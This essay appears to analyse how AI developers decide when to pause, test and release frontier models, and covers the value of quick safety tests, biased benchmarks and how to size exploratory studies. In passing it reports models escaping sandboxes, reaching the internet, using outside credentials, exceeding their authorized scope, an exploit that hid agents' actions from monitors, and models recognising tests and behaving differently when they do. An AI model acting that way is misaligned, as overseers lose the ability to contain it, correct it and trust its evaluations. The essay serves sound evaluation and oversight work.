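Developers moved several deadlines in 2026, for different reasons. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (August 18, 2026) that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company seems to have used the pause mainly to build safeguards, so the pause would be an example of waiting to reduce a danger rather than to measure it.

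A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI ran a study that could affect its decisions, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to OpenAI's account quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1.

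The study was probably worth the delay, because the pause was short and the study found real faults. OpenAI alone judged when the evidence was good enough. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate pilot review, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.

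OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI already had its answer, so more testing of the same model would have added little. It needed a model that behaved better, and evidence that it did. That evidence is harder to get for GPT-6.2 Astra because the model showed more signs of recognizing tests.

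According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, so its decision to wait now depends on their position as well as on its safeguards.

By September the company's chief executive was arguing for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

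Anthropic has nonetheless moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. Global News reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The extra time helped its staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic has not said publicly what result would end the delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ended because the work was finished or because January had arrived. The newsletter Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint, that Anthropic alone decides when the work counts as ready. It also describes a hold on the general release of some newer Anthropic models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. That condition is clearer because an outsider with access could test a classifier.

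### A minimum period before internal use

In November 2026, annawang proposed a legal minimum wait, starting at 10 days. It would apply to a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. To leave out harmless models, the rule would exempt those below a minimum level of capability. A developer that wrongly claimed exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

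A good reason to place the check before internal use is that the effects of internal use can be hard to reverse. If a model has helped write the code and design the training of its successor, withdrawing it later doesn't remove what it contributed. The developer may also struggle to trace those contributions, especially if the model tried to hide them.

In the release example, waiting without running a test is worse than releasing immediately. If the company holds the cleared models for three months, runs no test and then releases them, the loss is 4.6: 1.6 for the delay and 3.0 for the dangerous models over the remaining nine months. Immediate release gives a loss of 4.0. Running the rigorous test during the same wait lowers the loss to 2.0. Waiting is therefore useful only if a study can finish in that time and its result could change the decision.

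Waiting can also reduce the danger itself. If users spent those three months fixing the flaws that a dangerous model could exploit, and this halved the harm from a release, the loss would be 3.1 even without a test. Security work at the developer can have the same effect. So a wait can be worthwhile, but only if somebody uses the time to measure the danger or reduce it.

Ten days is little time for either. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Anthropic's 14-day wait includes 10 business days, half that, and a 60-day wait includes about 43. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, spent three of them on active work, and shared preliminary results six days before the release.

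Sequential testing raises another objection, because a fixed period makes a developer keep waiting after the evidence has settled the question. Annawang mentions the alternative of waiting until the developer meets some condition. This wastes less time, but somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met, and a developer in a hurry is a poor judge of its own evidence. A minimum number of days is easy to check, and evaluators who know they will have that long can plan a longer study. It would probably be best to combine a minimum period with a required result, and to start the period early enough in training that testing overlaps with work the developer would do anyway.

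According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would back his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days with mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Under his proposal, regulators could act on the results by blocking a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The exemption for safety work is harder to police because, as Tech Trenches objects, the developer decides which work qualifies.

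Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a different way for the wait to produce evidence. Under his amendment, no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would find failures that a few testers would miss. Releasing a model and studying it at the same time suits problems that a developer can correct on its own servers. It works much less well for a model that can carry out attacks, because the same 90 days would expose the public to the danger the wait was supposed to reveal. A limited release of such a model would produce less evidence but do less harm.

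### When rivals do not wait

A developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the release example, holding back a harmless model costs 10 over the year. Competition would have to raise that cost to about 21 before it was better to publish the weights, an irreversible step, without first waiting three months.

Waiting prevents less harm if another company is about to release an equally dangerous model. If half the harm would happen anyway, releasing now adds 2.0 to the loss and waiting adds 1.9, so the two options are nearly equal. Every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, their own releases cause the harm that each considered inevitable. A rule that binds them all removes the argument, and Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory because a single company that ignored the limits could endanger the public.

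Waiting before using a new model internally may slow AI progress less than it sounds. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These estimates rest on many guesses, but the mechanism is plausible.

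Gould and Bostock present the result as a weakness, since Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. For a wait meant to allow testing, it is closer to a strength, because the developer can finish a study while giving up little progress. The same rule cannot easily serve both purposes. A wait short enough for a developer to accept alone will do little to slow the industry, because a longer one would put the developer too far behind rivals that ignored the rule.

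The AI Futures Project doubts that an American slowdown would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. His group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. How long it waited would then depend on its lead, whether or not the safety studies had finished.

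## Checking that a quick study is not worse than none

In the release example, the tests' EVSI was zero at some priors but never negative, and this holds in general. The statisticians Jimmy Savage and I. J. Good each proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice for someone who updates on it correctly, as Graves (1989) recounts in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. Good's 1967 proof is the best known, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. A rushed safety test that meets the theorem's conditions can waste time and money but cannot lower the expected value of the decision. However, the conditions are easy to break, and a hurried team is likely to break them.

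### Why free information should never hurt

Let a₀ be the best action without the study, which in the example is holding the model. Whatever result x the study gives, the managers can still choose a₀. The best action after seeing x therefore has an expected loss no higher than that of a₀:

minₐ E[L(a, s) | x] ≤ E[L(a₀, s) | x]

Averaging both sides over all possible results gives the expected loss with the study on the left. On the right it gives the expected loss of a₀ without the study, because the probabilities after each result average back to the prior. With the quick test, 32% of models end up with a probability of 50% and 68% with 5.9%, which averages to the original 20%. The study therefore cannot raise the expected loss.

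The averaging works only if the managers know how often the test is wrong and revise their probability accordingly. The proof also assumes that getting the results takes no time or money and that running the test doesn't change what it measures, so nobody may alter the model or the results in response to the test. The results need not be clear-cut, because Graves extended the proof to people who are unsure what they have observed and who update by Richard Jeffrey's rule.

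Philosophers disagree about when the theorem holds. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions. Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian reply that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. Safety tests can have such costs. In a review of four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reports that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access.

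### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose the quick test flags half of all models at random. The managers believe that it catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, so they hold the models it flags and release the rest. Of 1,000 models, they release 100 dangerous ones, which adds 10 to the average loss, and hold back 400 harmless ones, which adds 4, for a total of 14. If they knew that the test was random, they would ignore it and hold every model, and the average loss would be 8.

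Good's theorem is about what people expect given their own beliefs. These managers expected the test to reduce their losses by 2.4, but it increased them by 6.

A test doesn't have to be that bad to do harm. If it raises 20% false alarms and catches a share d of dangerous models, the expected loss from following it is

20 × (1 − d) + 1.6

This is below 8 only if d is more than 68%. Below that same value, informed managers would ignore the test. If d is 60%, managers who take the test at face value lose 9.6. d can fall only 12 points from its assumed 80% before the quick test does harm, whereas the false-alarm rate can rise from 20% to 50%. At these costs, a team with little time should look for reasons the test might miss a danger before it looks for causes of false alarms.

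Managers can also know a test's error rates and still update badly on its result. Suppose they keep the rule "release whatever passes" for a new, more capable model with a 40% prior probability of being dangerous. If the model passes, it still has a 14% chance of being dangerous, so they should hold it. Following the old rule gives an expected loss of 9.2, compared with 6 for holding the model without a test.

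The third failure happens when people react to the test. If engineers train models on tasks like those in the test until dangerous models pass as often as harmless ones, the test flags 20% of each group. Following the test then has an expected loss of 17.6, almost as high as the 20 from releasing every model untested. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the engineers may only be fixing the failures that the test found.

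### Why a quick test may catch less than planned

Testers can measure only the abilities they manage to draw out of a model, and that takes time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but it got four and reduced the scope of its assessment, according to NPR. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. Weak testing tends to make models look less capable than they are, because it can miss an ability a model has but seldom finds one it lacks. If it misses the danger in one of every five dangerous models that the quick test would otherwise have caught, the detection rate falls from 80% to 64%, and following the test is worse than having no test.

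Correcting a study's results is harder when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic had run them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Either better behavior or better recognition of tests could explain that fall, as well as GPT-6 Astra's 0%.

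*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the newest figures on test recognition, which come from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and an AI judge scored them. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the judge found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Evaluation Awareness* gives about 29% for the earlier Mythos Preview, but it counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, which is a looser criterion.

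cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how recognition changes behavior, in either direction or size. The 43% therefore can't be turned into a correction to the 3.1%. It also depends on what the tools can detect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This is surprising because one would expect models to behave better when they recognize a test. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is about. Recognizing a test could therefore cause either misses or false alarms. In the release example, raising the false alarm rate by ten points adds 0.8 to the loss,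 while lowering the detection rate by ten points adds 2.0, so a team that doesn't know which error to expect should worry more about misses.

Faulty test items and graders cause errors too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and that some of the tasks have no solution. The 39% score therefore understates its success rate on the solvable tasks. According to Business Standard's account of Anthropic's guidance, an AI grader may accept a reply because it contains a warning, even if it also gives the harmful information. Scores can also change with the order of the answer options.

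### Several tests with the same flaw

A team short of time may run several quick tests and be reassured when they all agree. Suppose the company's model passes four. If the tests' errors were independent, the probability that the model is dangerous would fall from 20% to about 0.1%, below even the threshold of about 2% for publishing the weights.

Now suppose that one dangerous model in ten has a danger that appears only in long conversations, and all four tests use single prompts. Each test still catches 80% of dangerous models overall, but a model that passes all four has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, hardly less than the 5.9% after a single pass. Publishing the weights would carry an expected loss of 23, compared with 9.4 for holding the model.

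Widely used safety benchmarks share this flaw. Cisco (2026) points out that HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM are all single-turn by design, meaning they grade one reply to one prompt. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in finding gaps, but the design of those benchmarks is easy to check. Tests from the same builder can also share a fault. All four incidents that Anthropic reviewed happened in tests built by one partner.

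### Why more runs do not help

A formula shows how little extra runs do for a test that is not valid. Bias is the gap between what the test measures on average and the true value. Variance describes how much single runs scatter around the test's own average. Averaging n runs shrinks only the scatter, so

average squared error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose a model oversteps its limits in 10% of real tasks, but in only 4% of test tasks because it sometimes recognizes the test. The bias is 6 percentage points. This table compares that test with an unbiased one, giving the typical error (the square root of the formula) in percentage points:

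| Runs | Biased test | Unbiased test |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 0.3 |

Twenty-five runs of the unbiased test are as good as any number of runs of the biased one. Adding biased runs can even make matters worse, because the margin of error narrows around the wrong number. After 1,000 biased runs, the usual 95% interval would go from about 2.8% to 5.2%, and a reader would rule out a rate of 10%. In Anthropic's sandbox test, the 3.1% measured over 1,800 scenarios has a random error of about 0.4 points if the scenarios are independent. The uncertainty about test recognition, which no such interval includes, could be many times larger.

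Anthropic's tests of how Claude responds to users at risk show how large a bias can be. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single requests involving clear risk, and the newer Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In longer conversations the scores were 56% and 86%, according to a summary on learn-anthropic.pages.dev. When the models had to continue older real conversations from the middle, the scores were 36% and 91%. A team that tested only single requests would have seen two nearly equal models, however many requests it ran.

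Part of the gap may exist because lapses add up over a conversation. If a model replied well 97.2% of the time and its lapses were independent, only 57% of 20-reply conversations would be free of lapses. The long test is still the better guide for deciding whether vulnerable people should use the model, because they would have whole conversations with it.

A biased test can be good enough for comparing models. If the bias affects two models' scores equally, it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. OpenAI found that models which scored better on its test also tended to do better in real use, even though the settings differed. A team that only needs to know whether a new model is worse than the last could therefore rely on a test that gives the wrong absolute rate. But this works only if the bias stays the same from one model to the next, and the rise in Anthropic's recognition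 figures suggests that it may not.

### Checks that fit before a deadline

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) says that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wants developers to start by defining what they want to measure, checking AI graders against human judgment and reporting uncertainty. Reporting uncertainty deals with random error. The other two steps are ways to find bias, so they should come first when time is short.

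Defining the measure takes an afternoon. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) draws on her training as a biochemist to suggest asking what the test measured and what claims that supports. A model's ability to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, for example, is not direct evidence that it can help a user work out why an experiment failed. Checking the graders can be as simple as reading transcripts. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, Marius Buleandra of Anthropic was about to report that a new model had beaten its predecessor by nine points at analyzing data, but reading the model's transcripts gave him reason to doubt the gain.

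The next check is to run the test on a model known to have the danger. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a bug makes the quick test clear every model. Managers who follow the test without this check have an expected loss of 8.5, compared with 8 if they don't test at all. If they first try it on one known dangerous model, and trust it only if it flags that model, the expected loss falls to 6.5, which makes the test worth 1.5.

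Running a test on one known dangerous model can reveal that the test is broken, but not that it is mediocre. It would take roughly 85 such models to distinguish reliably between a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and one that catches 68%, and no team has that many. The known model also has to resemble the new one in the traits that affect whether the test works. The high escape rates of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 show that Anthropic's sandbox test can detect escapes, but not that it would detect them in a model that is better at recognizing tests. A developer can deliberately train a model to misbehave and use it to check the test, though researchers dispute how well such models represent future systems.

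For some tests, a team can use a few lines of code in place of the bad model. Anthropic's guidance warns that a model which refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusal rates while failing people who need help. A script that returns the same refusal to every message would get a perfect score on a test of refusal rates, so a team could find the flaw in the test in minutes. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks test builders to count both harmful replies and needless refusals as failures, which would lower the script's score.

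Testing a model known to lack the dangerous capability checks for the opposite fault, a false alarm. If a small, old model "solves" a set of hacking tasks, the answers are probably in its training data or available in the test environment. The new model's score on those tasks would then be weak evidence of its skill. This check matters most when the prior probability of danger is low, because most of the models that a test flags are then harmless.

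A second method is useful only if it goes wrong for different reasons. If the company adds a second test as accurate as the quick one and releases only models that pass both, its expected loss falls from 5.6 to 3.7, provided the tests' errors are independent. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, the loss stays at 5.6.

OpenAI describes three methods with different weaknesses. Fixed tests make it easy to compare models, but a model may recognize that it is being tested. Monitoring real work avoids many artificial cues, but it can miss rare failures, and when safeguards block an action, observers can't see what the model would have done next. AI agents that search for bad behavior can find rare failures, such as models using other people's credentials to finish a task. Before a deadline, the easiest second method to add is probably examining existing records of the developer's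 own use of the model.

The last check is to write down beforehand what the managers will do after each result. Suppose the quick test works as planned, but the managers are under pressure to release and dismiss some of its flags as false alarms. Half of all flagged models are false alarms, so dismissing a flag will often sound reasonable. If the managers dismiss half of the flags at random, their expected loss is 12.8. The test is worse than no test if they dismiss more than one flag in six.

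thezvi finds this step missing from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Gekker and colleagues give three properties a threshold should have. It should be reasonably easy to measure, it should correspond closely to the threat, and experts looking at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has exceeded it.

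The written plan should also cover what to do if the test fails its own checks. If there is no time to repair the test, the managers should choose as if nobody had run it. In the release example, that means holding the model, which has an expected loss of 8.

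## Choosing the standard for exploratory research

The managers in the release example decide once per model, while a research team choosing what to study next decides many times a year and can make different mistakes. It can waste a follow-up study on a false lead, an idea that looked promising in a first study but has no effect. Or it can miss a good idea because the first study didn't detect its effect. Teams seldom go back to ideas they have dropped, so missing a good one may mean losing everything it would have achieved.

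The formula for the action threshold applies here too, with a missed lead as the miss and a wasted follow-up as the false alarm. An idea that will probably fail can therefore deserve a follow-up, and the first study can be much weaker than one that supports a release. Weaker studies also need less staff time and computing, so a team can cover more ideas with the same resources. The value of covering more ideas depends on how much they vary in value.

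### Many small studies or one large one

Suppose a team can collect at most 1,000 observations, such as test conversations with a model. Each study splits its observations equally between a new idea and the usual method, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. An idea's effect is the difference between the two averages. The team follows up an idea if its measured effect is at least two standard errors above zero. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in that measurement.

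In the first case, 5% of ideas have an effect of 1 and the rest have none. A single study of 1,000 observations would almost certainly detect a good idea, but it tests only one idea, so on average the team finds 0.05 good ones. If the team runs 20 studies of 50 observations instead, the standard error of each is 0.28. A good idea then has a 94% chance of passing and a useless one a 2.3% chance. On average, one of the 20 ideas is good and 19 are useless, so the team finds 0.94 true leads and 0.43 false ones.

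In the second case, the ideas are much alike. Their effects follow a bell curve with an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so most ideas make things slightly worse and about one in six helps a little. The team adopts an idea only if its expected effect after the study is positive. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give a formula for the value of a study in this situation:

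value = s × [√θ × φ(m/√θ) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/√θ)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the effects, and m, their average divided by s, is −1. θ is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences between ideas rather than random error. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With 1,000 observations, θ is 0.71 and the single study is worth 0.0049. With 50 observations each, θ is 0.11 and the 20 studies together are worth 0.00025, so the large study is worth about 19 times as much.

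| Design | Very unequal ideas: true leads | Very unequal ideas: false leads | Similar ideas: expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 study of 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0049 |
| 2 studies of 500 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0062 |
| 10 studies of 100 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.0020 |
| 20 studies of 50 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.00025 |
| 50 studies of 20 | 1.48 | 1.08 | almost 0 |

The small studies fail in the second case because they almost never change the team's decision. A study of 50 observations would have to measure an effect of at least 0.8 before the idea's expected effect became positive, which happens in about one in 740 studies. A study of 1,000 needs to measure only 0.04, which happens 12% of the time. If the team kept its rule of two standard errors for the small studies and adopted every idea that passed, those ideas would do harm on average.

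### Testing the survivors

In the first case, 31% of the leads from the 20 small studies are false. Demanding three standard errors from the start would cut the average number of false leads to 0.03, but it would also cut the number of true ones from 0.94 to 0.70. The team would do better to keep the lenient cut-off and retest each lead with 200 new observations, demanding three standard errors then. That keeps nearly all the good ideas, and fewer than one in a thousand of the remaining leads is false. The retests need about 270 more observations on average.

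The retest needs new data because an idea passes the first round partly by luck. It may also need a different design. In slides on the history of online experiments, Kohavi (2016) describes a check of 52 claims from medical observational studies, including supposed benefits of vitamins, against later randomized trials. None of the claims held up, and for five the trials found a significant effect in the opposite direction. People who chose to take vitamins probably differed in other ways from those who did not. An AI safety idea that passed one kind of test should face another kind in the second round.

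The lenient cut-off is about right if missing a lead is eight times as bad as doing a follow-up. If it is a hundred times as bad, the best first-round cut-off is about 1.3 standard errors. The team would then find 0.99 true leads and follow up almost two false ones.

### Why fat tails favor small studies

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied whether companies that test product changes on random groups of users should run many small tests or a few large ones. Their answer depends on how often an idea turns out to be exceptionally good or bad. The distribution of effects has fat tails if such extremes are much more common than under a bell curve.

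The coefficient α describes how fat the tails are. The chance of an effect larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so a lower α means fatter tails. If α is 4, effects twice as large are 16 times as rare. If α is 1.3, they are only about two and a half times as rare, and a few ideas account for most of the total value.

When the total sample is small, the dividing line is at α = 3. A study can reliably spot only effects several times larger than its standard error. If a team uses four times as many observations on one idea, the standard error halves, and so does the smallest effect the study can spot. Adding up the value of all the effects above that size gives

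value of a study ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

where n is the number of observations. If α is 2, four times the sample doubles the value of a study, while four studies of the original size would be worth four times as much as one, so the team should spread its sample. If α is 4, four times the sample makes one study worth eight times as much, so the team should concentrate it. At 3, the two choices are equal.

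The first case above isn't strictly fat-tailed, because no idea has an effect larger than 1. But it also favors small studies because, as in fat-tailed cases, most of the value lies in a few ideas with effects large enough for a small study to detect.

Azevedo and colleagues tested the theory on about 1,500 experiments at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, averaging about 20 million users each. Their estimated tail coefficients for four measures of users' short-run experience were between 0.8 and 1.3, which indicates very fat tails. They calculated that running 20% more experiments, with correspondingly fewer users in each, would raise the expected gain by 18.5%. Bing could run that many more just by no longer screening out ideas before testing them.

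The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* describes another of these extreme successes at Bing. A proposed change to how the site displayed ads waited for months before anyone tried it. It took one engineer a few days and was worth more than $100 million a year. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple change produces a gain that large only once every few years. Engineers there admit they are bad at predicting which ideas will work, which is another reason to test many of them.

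The estimated coefficients were about 4 for two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important, so large experiments would be better for those measures. The best size for an experiment therefore depends on what it measures, even within one company, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to other settings.

Estimating a tail coefficient for AI safety research would take hundreds of studies scored on the same measure, which the field probably lacks. A team can still ask whether a really good idea would show up in a small study. Fifty conversations would make it obvious that a method had stopped a model from deceiving users half the time, but they wouldn't reveal a drop in a rare failure from 1% to 0.5%, even if preventing that failure was very valuable. Research on rare failures therefore usually needs large studies, or tests designed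 to make the failure more frequent.

### When similar ideas still call for many studies

Even when ideas are similar and their effects follow a bell curve, a team with enough data should run many studies, although each study has a minimum useful size. In the second case above, the value per observation is highest at about 400 observations per study, so two studies of 500 are better than one of 1,000. With 10,000 observations, the team should run about 25 studies of 400, which together are worth eight times as much as a single study of 10,000.

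The minimum size also depends on the design. If the team already knew precisely how the usual method performs, it could use all 50 observations in each study to test the new idea, which would halve the standard error. The 20 small studies would then be worth 0.0195 and the single large one 0.0072, reversing the earlier ranking. Sharing one well-measured baseline among many studies can therefore make small studies worthwhile.

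Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, found the same at Netflix. They fitted bell curves to the effects of past experiments and calculated that, if testing and adopting ideas cost nothing, the company should run far more experiments, each much smaller. For a test of 5 million users, the best cut-off was closer to a 50% false-positive rate than to the conventional 5%. In some of their simulations, the 5% rule lost nearly 80% of the possible gain.

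The 5% rule would be about right if adopting an idea took several engineers a year, which Sudijono and colleagues consider realistic for some ideas, or if a company weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. A fixed cost for each test lowers the best number of tests, but in every case they tried, the best number was still at least several times Netflix's current number. In AI safety, the fixed cost of a study may well be higher, since a team often has to build a new test for each idea. That favors fewer studies unless the team can reuse its tools.

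Azevedo, Mao and colleagues also show how expensive a conventional sample size can be. In their example, a firm with 1,000 shops can test a change that will probably lower revenue. The usual calculation calls for 890 shops, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5%, the effect the researchers consider worth noticing. If testing all 1,000 shops costs 1% of revenue, the best sample is 110 shops. With that sample the firm gains 0.16% of revenue on average, while with the conventional sample and the 5% rule it loses about 0.5%.

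### Which experiment to run first

In these models, a team runs all its studies at once. Most research projects have several steps, and the result of one determines whether the next is worth taking. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt (2018) considers projects in which every step has to succeed, and advises researchers to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. People tend to start with the easy steps, and if a hard one then fails, the earlier work is wasted.

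In one of his examples, task A takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and task B takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. If the researcher does B first, there is a 35% chance that it fails and saves the 12 hours A would have taken, or 4.2 hours on average. Doing A first saves only 0.2 hours on average, so B should come first.

For longer projects, comparing every possible order takes too much work. Steinhardt's shortcut assumes that a failure is equally likely to show itself at any moment during a task. With p for the chance of success and T for the time the task takes, the failure rate is

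λ = ln(1/p) / T

and the researcher should do the tasks in order from the highest rate to the lowest. Task B's rate is about 25 times that of task A. When the rates are close, the order depends on the assumption. For an easy task (30 minutes, 90%) and a hard one (4 hours, 40%), the shortcut puts the hard one slightly ahead. If failures come to light only at the end of a task, the easy one should go first.

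Steinhardt thinks a researcher can save more time by quickly checking whether each step is feasible before completing any of them. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and inspect them before building the rest. A researcher can also replace a difficult component with a version that uses information the real one wouldn't have, such as the correct answers, to see how well the whole system could work. If the system still performs badly, there is no point in building the real component.

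When every step of a project must succeed, reducing uncertainty quickly is the same as learning quickly whether to stop. In other projects, the team should first leave out any experiment whose result would not change what the team does next.

Steinhardt admits that he made up his numbers and that nobody can estimate such chances well. His evidence that the method works is his own experience. He made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project about every four months, though he had made other changes too. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that experience, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

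Steinhardt's warning about failed experiments qualifies the case for small studies. There may be a thousand ways to carry out an idea, and an experiment tries only one. In the first case above, a study of 50 observations had a 94% chance of recognizing a good idea. If only half of the reasonable ways to carry it out work, the chance falls to 47%, and a larger sample would hardly help. Steinhardt therefore wants researchers to find out why an attempt failed, and to rule out an approach only with a solid argument that it can't work. A team can drop an idea after one weak study because it has better ones to try, but it should record the idea as untested in other forms.

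### Experiments on weak stand-ins

Much exploratory work in AI safety uses today's models as stand-ins for more dangerous ones that don't exist yet. In 2025, researchers debated online whether such experiments are worth running. Proponents conceded that the stand-ins are poor, but argued that most of the important work will happen in the short period between training the first model that could cause a catastrophe and putting it to use inside the company. They expected researchers' time to be very scarce then and each day of delay to matter greatly, so they thought it worth spending months now to save days, or even hours, later.

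On this view, the experiments are useful even though their exact results mean little. They help researchers choose which technique to try first, produce reusable software, and show who is good at which kind of work.

A critic objected that people conclude too much from poor stand-ins and can then fail to notice a fatal problem. The researcher who made the argument agreed that this is a real problem, especially for newcomers, but replied that people should take only qualitative lessons, such as the order in which to try techniques. The critic answered that even those lessons may not carry over if the stand-in is poor enough, and that experienced researchers often misjudge what their experiments measure.

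In an invented example, a researcher spends 60 days now comparing two techniques, only one of which will work on the dangerous model. Trying the wrong one first would waste two days. Without the study, the team picks the wrong one half the time and loses one day on average. If the study's ranking has a 70% chance of holding for the dangerous model, the average loss falls to 0.6 days, a saving of 0.4. The study is then worthwhile only if a day in the critical period is worth at least 150 of the researcher's days now. If the software from the study also saves a full day, that threshold falls to about 43.

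Those ratios would be hard to believe if only one person's time were at stake, but a delay can hold up a whole team. If 50 people are waiting, each day of delay loses 50 working days, and a ratio of 43 is easy to reach. If the ranking has only a 50% chance of carrying over, the comparison saves nothing, and the study is worth doing only if the software alone justifies it.

The argument in favor holds only if the critical period is short and recognizable, and either the lessons carry over more often than chance or the tools stay useful. The objection holds only if researchers act on the lessons more firmly than they deserve. If a lesson is wrong, a team that tries the recommended technique first and then checks it on the real model loses at most two days, but a team that has dropped the other technique may end up relying on one that doesn't work. Taking only qualitative lessons is therefore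 a sound rule when the team will test again on the real model, but it offers little protection when the team won't have time to.

The critical period may also be hard to recognize. Another participant noted that a company might add and replace parts of a system gradually, so that nobody notices when the whole becomes dangerous. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that people who expect most of the relevant work to happen in that period may lack ideas for what to do now, though it grants that their view makes some sense if AI comes to dominate alignment research.

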